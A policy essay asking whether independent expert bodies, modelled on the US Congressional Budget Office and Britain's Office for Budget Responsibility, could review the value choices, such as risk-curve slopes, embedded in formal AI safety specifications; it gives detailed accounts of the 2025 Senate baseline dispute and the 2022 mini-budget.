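# Independent expert bodies as public reviewers of the value choices in formal AI specifications

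## Formal AI specifications and the value choices inside them

A formal AI specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers write one so that a computer can check the system against it. Writing one involves value choices, which are decisions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much worse one accident that kills a thousand people is than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. These choices affect everyone the system might harm, but most citizens cannot read or check the formulas that contain them.

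Other technical fields have faced the same difficulty. Few legislators could rerun a budget forecast, and few homeowners could test the hurricane model behind their insurance premium, so governments have set up independent expert bodies to examine such work for them. A similar body might examine AI specifications. The long record of the existing bodies bears on whether it would stay independent and whether its scrutiny would give the public any real influence over the value choices.

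### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is one ambitious plan for using formal specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, points out that testers who find no dangerous behaviour have not shown that none exists. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. The paper calls for developers of safety-critical systems to supply a quantitative guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Three components produce this guarantee.

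The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It predicts what would follow from a given output of the AI. Some world models are black-box simulators learned from data. Under the most demanding standards, human experts audit every part of the model, or mathematicians prove that it is a sound simplification of physical law. Because people are hard to model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible human behaviours and checking the system against each one. Somebody must then decide which behaviours to include.

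The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, using the terms of the world model. For a self-driving car, it might be a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered so that some take priority over others. Whether the car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist depends on that ordering.

The verifier assesses how far the system meets the specification, given the world model. The strongest result is a formal proof that the system never breaks the specification. A weaker result is a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will.

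All of this depends on the world model. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)^n in the real world. With an error chance of one in a million per step, confidence falls to about 37 per cent after a million steps. They reply to critics that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

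A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof that no human could follow, but no such program can check whether the specification requires the right thing. Under the framework's definition, the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The definition leaves open who should deliberate and how.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that their approach makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can audit a concrete specification and challenge its assumptions. This is surely true compared with a neural network that nobody can interpret, but only people who can read the published formulas can audit or challenge them.

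### How far the method has come

Formal specifications are routine for narrow systems. Engineers write them for controllers that keep a drone within a safe region, collision avoidance in robots and software in medical devices. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified components such as the operating-system core seL4 into real machines, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by expert testers.

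Open-ended systems are harder to specify formally. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the specification has to define harm, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a powerful system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it and still give harmful advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities and describes the world models this approach needs as still "challenging to construct".

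Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has put £59 million into a programme of this kind. In October 2024 it took up the question of who should set the specifications, with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted to know which tools would let representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and how to strike a bargain when their differences are irreconcilable. The page on the winners, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists six teams. One works on combining people's safety preferences, another on "deliberative AI specifications", and the rest on topics including law-following AI and verification that protects privacy.

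The programme behind those grants has since changed course. In 2024 it set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, stopped the machine-learning strand in November 2025 because he expected commercial models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she moves the £18 million meant for that strand into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight new projects have £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA dropped a planned second round on cyber-physical systems, in which software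 controls physical processes. The programme ends in 2027.

So the method is still some way from governing general-purpose AI, and the specifications now in use seldom cause political disputes. Nobody objects, for example, to the requirement that only a valid password should open a machine. The value choices are worth examining early because proofs are getting easier to produce. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still understand and audit. Her thesis describes specifications as reflecting choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and lists the legitimacy of those choices among the programme's open problems.

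### One proof, two verdicts

ARIA's call mentions one device by which a society can state how much risk it accepts, the F–N curve. It limits how often accidents killing N or more people may occur, for every N. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula, which in simple notation is

F(N) = C / N^a

Here F(N) is the highest permitted frequency per year. The constant C sets the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent a sets how fast the limit tightens as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with steepness a, so engineers speak of slope 1 or slope 2.

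If C = 10^-3, a fatal accident is permitted once in a thousand years. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, a slope of 1 permits a frequency of 10^-6 a year (once in a million years), while a slope of 2 permits 10^-9 (once in a billion). Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI system controlling a chemical plant will cause such accidents less often than 10^-7 a year, and no tighter bound is available. With the same world model and proof, the system meets the slope-1 limit by a factor of ten but fails the slope-2 limit, because its proven bound is a hundred times too high.

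TU Delft calls slope 1 "risk neutral" and slope 2 "risk averse". If a plant is exactly on a slope-1 line, accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths contribute as many expected deaths per year as accidents with 10 to 100. If it is on a slope-2 line, the larger accidents contribute only a tenth as many. Accident statistics can't settle which slope is right, because the choice depends on how people value preventing large accidents. Someone who thinks a disaster harms a community in ways that scattered deaths do not has a reason to prefer slope 2, but someone who counts every death equally has a reason to object, since the money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives elsewhere.

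Regulators have chosen differently. The Dutch criterion for hazardous installations has C = 10^-3 and slope 2, as in the example. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), fixed a single point. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes that this point lies on a line of slope 1. If that assumption holds, C is 10^-2 and the two countries' limits compare as follows.

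| Deaths in one accident | British line (slope 1) | Dutch line (slope 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

The imagined system, with its proven bound of one in ten million years, would pass in Britain and fail in the Netherlands.

The two lines have different legal effects, so the gap between them doesn't mean that British plants are thousands of times more dangerous. The British line is the limit of tolerable risk, and operators below it must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities use their line as a reference. They may approve a plant that exceeds it, but they must give reasons for accepting any plant, whether above or below the line. The disagreement about large accidents is still real. HSE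 told its inspectors to use the expected number of deaths, and said that recent research had questioned building an explicit aversion to large accidents into the mathematics.

HSE derived the British point from the risks of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed these risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the result applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. ARIA's call expresses interest in adapting such curves to high-stakes AI. By HSE's reasoning, a limit for AI would need its own justification.

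There are other choices besides the slope. HSE found no general agreement on how to weigh the death of a child against that of an old person, or how to weigh harm to future generations. In the Netherlands, advisers on flood defence proposed multiplying the acceptable individual risk by a factor that ranges from 100 for a voluntary risk such as mountain climbing to 0.01 for a mostly involuntary one such as living near a factory. An AI specification would have to place the risks it covers somewhere on that scale.

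### Who answers for the choice

One response is to ask the people affected. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for working out which options a society consents to. Co-author Markus Brill leads the ARIA team on safety preferences. Each voter scores every option and marks those she finds acceptable. The simplest rule admits an option once a fixed share of voters accept it. But this rule cannot distinguish scattered, mild dislike from the united opposition of a minority that would bear the harm. The paper therefore gives groups of voters a veto in proportion to their size. A group of 20 per cent of voters can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them rank more than 80 per cent of the alternatives above it.

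This work is useful, but somebody must still choose the required share, which is itself a value choice. Dong and colleagues leave it to the application, with 90 per cent in some settings and 40 in others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about methods for combining preferences in general. It treats each method as carrying its own moral priorities, and argues that in high-stakes settings both the method and the safety boundary may need "participatory or institutional justification". Voters also have to know what they are scoring, and a slope of 1 or 2 means little to most people until somebody translates it into accidents and costs.

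Asking people once is different from being answerable to them. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a legislature, a court or the electorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

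A developer that publishes its specification supplies information, but in a form that hardly any forum can use. A member of parliament who learns that the chemical plant's AI is "proved safe" cannot tell that the same proof would fail under the Dutch limit. She will not ask about the slope, so there is no debate, and whoever chose the slope faces no consequences.

An expert intermediary is a body with specialist knowledge that examines technical work for people who cannot examine it themselves. It could tell a member of parliament what to ask. People dispute whether this would amount to democratic accountability, since the experts are unelected. Existing intermediaries follow three broad models, though some mix them.

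A scorekeeper publishes official estimates of what a proposal would cost, without recommending for or against it. The US Congressional Budget Office does this for bills before Congress. For the plant, a scorekeeper would estimate how much moving from slope 1 to slope 2 would cost and how many deaths it might prevent, but would not advise whether to make the change.

A scientific assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews a whole body of research and reports what the evidence supports and how confident the experts are. Such a panel might establish how well anyone can estimate the frequency of accidents that kill a thousand people.

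A model reviewer examines a particular model against published standards and accepts or rejects it. Florida has a commission that does this for the hurricane models used to set insurance rates. Such a reviewer would examine the plant's world model and could reject it. This gives the reviewer more direct power than a scorekeeper or a panel, and gives developers more reason to want allies among its members.

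How an expert body behaves under pressure depends less on its formal model than on who appoints its members and whether the same people can remove them. It also depends on who funds the body, especially if the funder can cut the budget after an awkward report, and on who sets the assumptions. An office that must take its world model from the developer can check little beyond the arithmetic. The hardest test comes when a finding is unwelcome. The developer or the minister may have to answer it in public, or may be free to ignore it and replace the people who wrote it.

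## The US Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated the budgetary effects of bills for the US Congress since 1975, and many countries have set up similar offices. CBO measures a bill's effect against a baseline, which is an assumed course of events. In June 2025 a Senate chairman chose the baseline for one of CBO's largest estimates. CBO published that estimate and then a second one on its usual baseline, and the two differed by about $3.8 trillion.

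### Why Congress wanted its own figures

A 1921 law put the president in charge of budget planning and gave him a bureau to produce the numbers. Congress had nothing comparable. According to CBO's history page, conflict between Congress and the president peaked in the summer of 1974, when members objected to President Nixon's threats to withhold money that Congress had approved for programmes he opposed. Congress then passed the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which limited such withholding, created a Budget Committee in each house, and established CBO to supply figures to both committees and to Congress as a whole. The House had first proposed something smaller, a staff for the two new committees, according to the conference statement printed by Congress (1975).

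Philip Joyce, who once worked at CBO and later wrote a book about it, told a House committee that before 1974 the only figures came from the executive branch, which naturally assumed that the president's policies would work (Joyce, 2021, *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*).

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint CBO's director after considering recommendations from the House and Senate Budget Committees. By law, they must ignore party affiliation. In practice, the two committees take turns recommending a candidate, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019). The director serves a renewable four-year term. Either house can remove a director by simple resolution, though neither has done so. Congress can also weaken the office by failing to agree on a director,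 and CBO went almost two years without a permanent one from 1987 to 1989.

The House and Senate backed different candidates for first director, and the Senate's, the economist Alice Rivlin, got the job. Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015) reports her saying that the most important early decision was to make no recommendations. CBO would set out options and their consequences but would not tell Congress what to do. She said this had allowed her and her successors to defend the office for 40 years against members who disliked an estimate. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin (2018) called the rule her most important contribution to the office's credibility.

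CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* says the office also avoids recommendations on principle, because policy choices involve value judgements that it "does not and should not make". But an estimate also contains value choices, even without a recommendation.

### How the office prices a bill

CBO begins with its baseline, a projection of federal spending and revenue over the next ten years that assumes current laws generally stay in place. It is meant as a benchmark, not a prediction. Analysts then estimate how the bill would change each item in the baseline. They allow for people's reactions, such as farmers planting different crops under a new farm policy, and aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. By law, the official estimates for tax provisions come from the nonpartisan staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, and CBO includes them in its own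 estimate. The bill's "score", as it is known in Washington, is the sum of the changes over the ten years.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a programme costs $50 billion a year and will expire in two years, and a bill renews it at $45 billion a year, starting now. If the baseline assumes that the programme continues, the bill saves $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over the decade. If the baseline assumes that it expires, the bill saves $10 billion over the first two years and then adds $45 billion in spending in each of the next eight, for a net cost of $350 billion.

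Congress settled most such questions by law in 1985, but the "current law" baseline has exceptions, which CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) lists. The office must assume that most programmes spending more than $50 million a year continue after they expire. It must also assume that Social Security will pay pensions in full after 2033, when CBO expects the trust fund to run out and the law would cut them by about a quarter. In the January 2025 baseline, these and similar rules added $3.1 trillion to projected deficits over ten years, before interest. Food assistance accounted for $1.1 trillion of spending and pensions for $1.4 trillion.

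The baseline assumes that food assistance will continue past its expiration date, but that income-tax cuts will expire on schedule. Renewing food assistance therefore adds no cost relative to the baseline, while renewing a tax cut adds its full cost. There may be good reasons for this difference, but Congress chose it, and no evidence about the economy could have settled the choice.

### Conventions that carry value choices

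In 1994 CBO decided to count the premiums that President Clinton's health plan would have required employers and households to pay as part of the federal budget, reasoning that the government would be compelling the payments. Employers and households would have paid the same amounts either way, but by this measure the plan made the federal government much larger, and opponents could more easily describe the premiums as taxes. In 2008, with another health reform in prospect, CBO published guidance that covered mandated insurance payments before Congress took up the bills. Joyce credits this guidance with removing some of the guesswork from drafting.

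A second convention is to leave a bill's effect on total output out of most CBO estimates, because most bills are too small to have a noticeable one. A House rule adopted in 2015 requires estimates for major bills to include this effect and its consequences for the budget, where practicable. In 2025, applying the rule raised the estimated cost of the House version of that year's tax bill, even though growth brings in revenue. Under the usual method, the bill increased the deficit before interest by $2.4 trillion. CBO's *H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* found that economic effects would reduce that figure by $85 billion, but that the total came to $2.8 trillion once higher interest rates were also counted.

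How strongly an economy responds to a tax cut is an empirical question, but which bills should get credit for growth, and over how many years, is partly a matter of choice. A children's programme that raises earnings 20 years later gets almost no credit for that increase within a ten-year window. Such a window can also leave out costs. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *New CBO Data Reveals Republicans’ Budget Plans Explode the Debt and Deficit*, a statement by Democratic senators, CBO projected that permanent tax cuts would raise the national debt to 214 per cent of GDP by 2054, compared with 166 per cent under current law.

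CBO's broadest convention is to estimate mainly costs. Joyce gives the example of a policy that helps people live longer, which looks more expensive because they receive government-funded health care for more years. He agrees that Congress should weigh benefits, but opposes giving CBO the task, because benefits are harder to measure in dollars and a full comparison would come close to a recommendation. A scorekeeper for AI specifications would face the same difficulty. It could estimate the cost of a stricter limit on large accidents fairly easily, but valuing the prevented accidents would require the sort of judgement that CBO avoids.

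These conventions matter because members write bills to suit them. Marketplace's *How the CBO became God in Washington's budget battles* (2019) quotes Senator Chuck Grassley as saying that CBO "is God" on Capitol Hill. President Obama had promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit, and Joyce writes that many provisions of the Affordable Care Act took their final form because the drafters knew how CBO would score them. Estimates often match a bill's stated target exactly. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* treats this as a welcome result of the exchange between the office and Congress. It also means that laws are written to fit the score even where it differs from what people care about.

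### One bill and two baselines

The 2017 tax cuts were due to expire after 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Reconciliation Measures Enacted into Law Since 1980* (2025) counts 24 such measures enacted between 1980 and July 2025. The Senate's "Byrd rule" does not allow a reconciliation bill to increase deficits after the budget window ends. On a current-law baseline, which assumes the tax cuts expire, a permanent extension adds to deficits indefinitely and so needs matching savings.

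A current-policy baseline assumes that the tax cuts continue, so extending them is counted as costing nothing. The two houses had adopted a budget resolution that let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, use such a baseline. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, and CBO measured the Senate bill against a baseline that already included them. On 28 June, CBO (2025) estimated on this basis that the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over 2025–2034. A day later it published an estimate against its own January baseline, which showed the bill increasing deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion.

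| Change over 2025–2034 | Chairman's baseline | CBO's January baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | down $0.8 trillion | down $4.5 trillion |
| Spending | down $1.3 trillion | down $1.2 trillion |
| Deficit, whole bill | down $0.5 trillion | up nearly $3.3 trillion |
| Deficit, tax title alone | down $0.3 trillion | up nearly $3.5 trillion |
| Tax title after 2034 | no increase in deficits | increase in deficits |

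Dillard (2025) described the $507.6 billion as a cost in a Bloomberg report, *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*. CBO's table gives the figure a minus sign, which marks a lower deficit. The annual figures in the same table show that even on the chairman's baseline, deficits rise by $492 billion over the first five years, and the net saving comes entirely from the second five.

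Republicans had a reasonable case for their baseline. Few people in Washington expected all the tax cuts to lapse, so a baseline that assumed they would was a poor guide to what the bill would change. Senate Majority Leader John Thune traced the practice to a Democratic chairman in 1977. Roll Call's *‘Current policy’ debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* lists later examples. The Bush and Obama administrations both used adjusted baselines in their budgets. When Congress extended most of the Bush tax cuts after the 2012 election, the White House said the package cut deficits by over $600 billion, though it cost nearly $4 trillion measured against current law. Republicans could also have pointed to food assistance, which the official baseline already assumes will continue.

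A Democratic aide answered that none of these cases had used a current-policy baseline within reconciliation on anything like this scale. In the nearest precedent, Democrats used their budget resolution for 2022 to tell CBO to assume continued funding for Head Start, a programme for young children. This took only about $19 billion off the cost of a bill. The House passed that provision, but the Senate never took it up.

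The more serious objection is that some costs can go uncounted. Suppose Congress passes a five-year tax cut, and the score counts five years of lost revenue. Before the cut expires, Congress makes it permanent and scores the extension as costing nothing, because the baseline assumes that current policy continues. No estimate includes the cost from the sixth year onwards. In *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making*, Driessen (2025) writes that the Senate's baseline suppressed $3.8 trillion in revenue losses. He warns that baselines dictated by policymakers could also ruin objective estimates of later proposals.

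The timing also counts against the chairman's choice. The 1985 rules favour some kinds of spending, but they apply to every bill, and Congress wrote them long before anyone knew which bills they would help. Graham's adjustment applied to a bill his own party was writing. Republican Senator Bill Cassidy argued with Graham about this on the Senate floor and spoke of opening Pandora's box, though he voted for the budget resolution. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, called the Senate's plan a dangerous precedent.

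### Section 312 and the Senate's ruling

CBO had no power to insist on its own baseline, because its estimates are advisory. Under section 312 of the Budget Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Determinations and points of order* (2018), each house relies on its own Budget Committee's estimates to determine the levels of spending and revenue. Congress gave the section this wording in the *Budget Enforcement Act of 1997*. The clause mentions neither CBO nor baselines. Graham interpreted the power to make estimates as including the power to choose the baseline. "Determining the baseline is my job, not anybody else's," he told reporters. Thune cited a staff report from 2022, when Bernie Sanders chaired the committee, which said that the chair "makes the call on questions of numbers".

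The committee's senior Democrat, Jeff Merkley, asked CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, whether the tax title would raise deficits by more than $1.5 trillion over the decade and whether it would raise them in any year after 2034. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, Swagel (2025) answered yes to both on the January baseline. In footnotes, he gave the opposite results for the chairman's baseline.

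The Senate decided the dispute on the floor. A senator who thinks a bill breaks the budget rules can raise a point of order, a formal objection on which the presiding officer rules. Republican senator Bill Hagerty, who was presiding, announced that he must rely on the Budget Committee's determinations and would sustain no budgetary objection unless Graham confirmed it was valid. Merkley appealed, citing Swagel's letter, and the Senate rejected the appeal 53 to 47 along party lines, as The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority* reports. The bill's sponsors had in effect gained control of the test their bill had to pass. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July.

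CBO's second score did not stop the bill or, as far as the record shows, force any change to it, but it did prevent the chairman's figure from becoming the only official one. News reports led with the $3.3 trillion figure, and Merkley could quote a neutral official against the ruling. David Schweikert, a House Republican, proposed an amendment that would have required CBO and the Joint Committee to use current-law scoring (*Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1*, 2025). CBO also kept using the January baseline after the vote. Against that baseline, it estimated that the enacted law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits before interest (American Action Forum, *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

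Senators therefore voted with both figures in front of them, and voters could find out what the choice of baseline had hidden. An equivalent reviewer for an AI specification would have to report whether a system passes under the developer's assumptions, but could also publish the result under its own. The right to publish that second result would be valuable even if the reviewer could not block the system. It would also be easy to lose, since it depends on the reviewer having a standing baseline that nobody chose for the case at hand.

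### Charges of bias and error

In 2025, the bill's supporters accused CBO of partisan bias and a poor record. *Merkley Flaunts New CBO Letter Saying OBBB Will Hike Deficit* (2025), from the advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, reported that critics dismissed a later CBO analysis as more of the same. At a House hearing that November, members questioned the office's accuracy and pressed Swagel on an independent audit.

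The evidence for partisan bias is thin. Swagel served in the Treasury under President George W. Bush and was reappointed in 2023, as the Associated Press (2025) noted. CBO's estimates are better evidence than the background of one director in an office with 270 staff. In the same period, CBO estimated that President Trump's tariffs would cut deficits by $2.8 trillion over a decade. American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* set that figure beside the administration's argument that tariff revenue would offset the bill. Under Rivlin, the office had challenged the energy policy of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, and the budget projections of Ronald Reagan, a Republican. Even CBO's critics at the hearing found some of its work useful. The House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025) opens with Swagel confirming that the new law lowers health insurance premiums.

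Accuracy is harder to judge. In 2022 CBO predicted that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of September 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde said that actual collections were $1.3 billion, or 18 per cent of that. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only particular initiatives and that the tax service had never tracked the total. CBO had also lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the service was slow to hire and train auditors. Clyde's percentage therefore compares part of the collections with a forecast of the total, but without a measured total CBO cannot show that its original estimate was right either.

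In 2025 CBO reviewed its past projections of debt and deficits and compared its economic forecasts with those of other organisations, according to its annual transparency report (CBO, 2026). It has also published code that lets outsiders repeat its evaluations of the budget projections. But these reviews test the baseline and the forecasts behind it, while the critics were mostly attacking its cost estimates for individual bills. Joyce explains that CBO does not review those estimates systematically because Congress never enacts most of the bills, and when a law alters an existing programme, nobody can later separate the spending it caused from the rest. He found little evidence that CBO systematically underestimates costs. That counts against the charge of consistent bias, though the finding comes from a sympathetic former employee and does not supply an error rate.

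Outsiders can check some of CBO's models directly. The Yale Budget Lab, for example, used CBO's published code for taxes on capital to build its own open model. Full replication is often impossible because many estimates use tax records or other legally confidential data. Writing up a model for outsiders also takes analysts' time away from producing estimates, and Rivlin told Congress that more transparency would require more staff. A body that reviewed AI systems using developers' confidential data would face the same limits.

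The two scores in the June 2025 dispute covered the same bill and drew on the same agencies' work. Nearly all of the $3.8 trillion difference between them came from different assumptions about expiring tax cuts. Better forecasting would therefore not have resolved the dispute, and an audit of CBO's models would not have found an error behind the difference.

### The office in 2026

CBO has continued to publish unwelcome figures. In February 2026, it explained how it had estimated the law's economic effects (CBO 2026). In March, CBO's *Legislation Enacted in the First Session of the 119th Congress* (2026) estimated that the laws passed during the 2025 session would add $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034. The office has also promised to release more of its models, including its tariff model.

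CBO's main practical problem is capacity. Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* asked Congress for $75.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 8.2 per cent. CBO has asked for money to expand to 285 staff, and says it receives far more requests than it can meet. Some outside critics want both more scrutiny and more resources. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* supports mandatory annual hearings before both Budget Committees and enough funding to keep up with CBO's workload.

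Swagel was still director in June 2026, when the Senate Budget Committee (2026) wrote to ask him for further work on the law's long-term interest costs. His term ends on 3 January 2027, though he may stay until congressional leaders appoint a successor. Whoever holds the post will work under the Senate's 2025 ruling, which a future chairman of either party could cite when choosing a baseline.

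## Budget forecasters in Britain and the Netherlands

CBO works for a legislature. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the forecast that ministers base their Budget on, and the Dutch planning bureau CPB costs rival parties' plans before an election. The OBR and CPB both rely on baselines, as CBO did when it scored the Senate's tax bill twice, but their rules differ on who chooses the assumptions.

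### The OBR and stated policy

Until 2010 the Treasury produced Britain's official forecasts, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) made the final decisions on them. George Osborne, who became Chancellor that May, argued that this tempted chancellors to adjust the forecast to suit the Budget. He set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce the forecasts instead. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 established it in law and required it to report on whether the public finances are sustainable. A committee of three, including the chair, is responsible for the forecasts. The Treasury recruits its members, according to the OBR's annual report for 2025–26, but the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons must consent before the Chancellor can appoint or dismiss one.

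The OBR forecasts the economy, tax revenue and public spending, checks the Treasury's costing of each new measure, and judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its fiscal targets. The 2011 Act requires it to work from the government's policies and forbids it to consider the effects of alternatives, so it cannot cost an opposition party's plans. If a stated policy looks implausible, the OBR can point out the risk but must still include the policy in its central forecast.

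Fuel duty is the usual example. The stated policy was that the duty would rise with inflation, so the forecasts counted the extra revenue, but from 2011 chancellors cancelled the rise year after year.

The rule stops unelected forecasters from second-guessing ministers about their intentions. It also lets a chancellor meet a target on paper by promising a tax rise that few people expect. Under the same rule, a reviewer of AI specifications would have to accept a developer's statement that a human will supervise every decision, even if the developer had dropped such supervision from its last three products.

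### The 2022 mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, Chancellor for less than three weeks, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it, but he did not accept. The law required two forecasts a year but not one for every big announcement, so he was free to refuse.

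The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on the following Monday. The yield on 30-year government bonds, the return investors demand for lending to the state over that period, rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within days. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of long-dated bonds between 28 September and 14 October to steady the market. Kwarteng lost his job on the day the purchases ended. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned.

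Ignoring the forecaster may not fully explain the market reaction, because several other things moved the markets in the same week. Interest rates were rising around the world, and the US Federal Reserve had raised its own by three-quarters of a point on 21 September. A day later the Bank of England confirmed that it would start selling some of its government bonds. The government had also promised a very expensive energy subsidy.

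Pension funds then made the fall much worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds' lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to this forced selling.

No one can separate the effect of the missing forecast from the effect of the tax cuts. Investors might have sold just as fast if the OBR had published a forecast showing how much the government would have to borrow. Ministers' later behaviour is better evidence of the OBR's importance. When Hunt badly needed investors to believe his figures, he delayed his full plan until 17 November and published it with an OBR forecast.

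Labour passed the Budget Responsibility Act 2024 soon after winning that year's election. Before a minister announces tax or spending measures above a set size, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a report on them. The government set the threshold at 1 per cent of GDP, which the 2022 package would have exceeded. If a minister announces such measures before the Treasury has asked, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce a report as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt.

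The Act lets the OBR start work without an invitation, though it gives the OBR no power to block anything. In 2022, the OBR had a draft forecast but no right to publish an updated one against the Chancellor's wishes. It is now much harder for a minister to avoid scrutiny by not commissioning it.

### A leak and a new chair

The OBR caused its next crisis itself. Coast FM's *OBR chief Richard Hughes resigns after budget leak investigation* (2025) reports that outsiders opened its forecast online at 11.35am on 26 November 2025, about an hour before Chancellor Rachel Reeves began presenting the Budget. The document revealed what was in her speech. Tom Josephs, a member of the OBR's committee, apologised to the House of Commons Treasury Committee for disrupting both the Budget statement and Prime Minister's Questions.

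The OBR's *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), released on 1 December, examined how a file came to be published too soon. James Murray, a Treasury minister, told MPs that it had found "systemic issues" behind the worst failure in the office's 15-year history, according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *OBR*. Markson's *HMT launches search for next OBR chair* (2026) reports Murray as saying that the problem was not new and that people were believed to have seen sensitive information early on previous occasions.

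Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned the same day. He had been in the post since 2020 and had won reappointment for a second five-year term only that July. City AM's *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog* describes pressure on him from the government after the leak. Reeves promised in HM Treasury's *Update on the Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* to protect the OBR's independence. The investigation criticised how the office handled confidential documents, not the quality of its forecasts, so the resignation is weak evidence of political interference. But it left the Treasury to find a new chair for a body that judges the Treasury's plans.

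The two remaining committee members ran the office in the meantime. At the investigation's suggestion, the National Cyber Security Centre looked further into early access to the forecasts, and the Treasury reviewed information security more broadly (the OBR's *Publication of the National Cyber Security Centre’s report into early access* links to both reports). The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) explains the office's new interim arrangements for publishing, which use the government's main website alongside its own.

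In June 2026 the Chancellor nominated Jonathan Haskel as chair. Haskel is an economist at Imperial College London who had spent six years on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee (HM Treasury's *Chancellor Announces Jonathan Haskel as Preferred Chair*). The Treasury Committee confirmed him on 16 July, seven and a half months after Hughes left.

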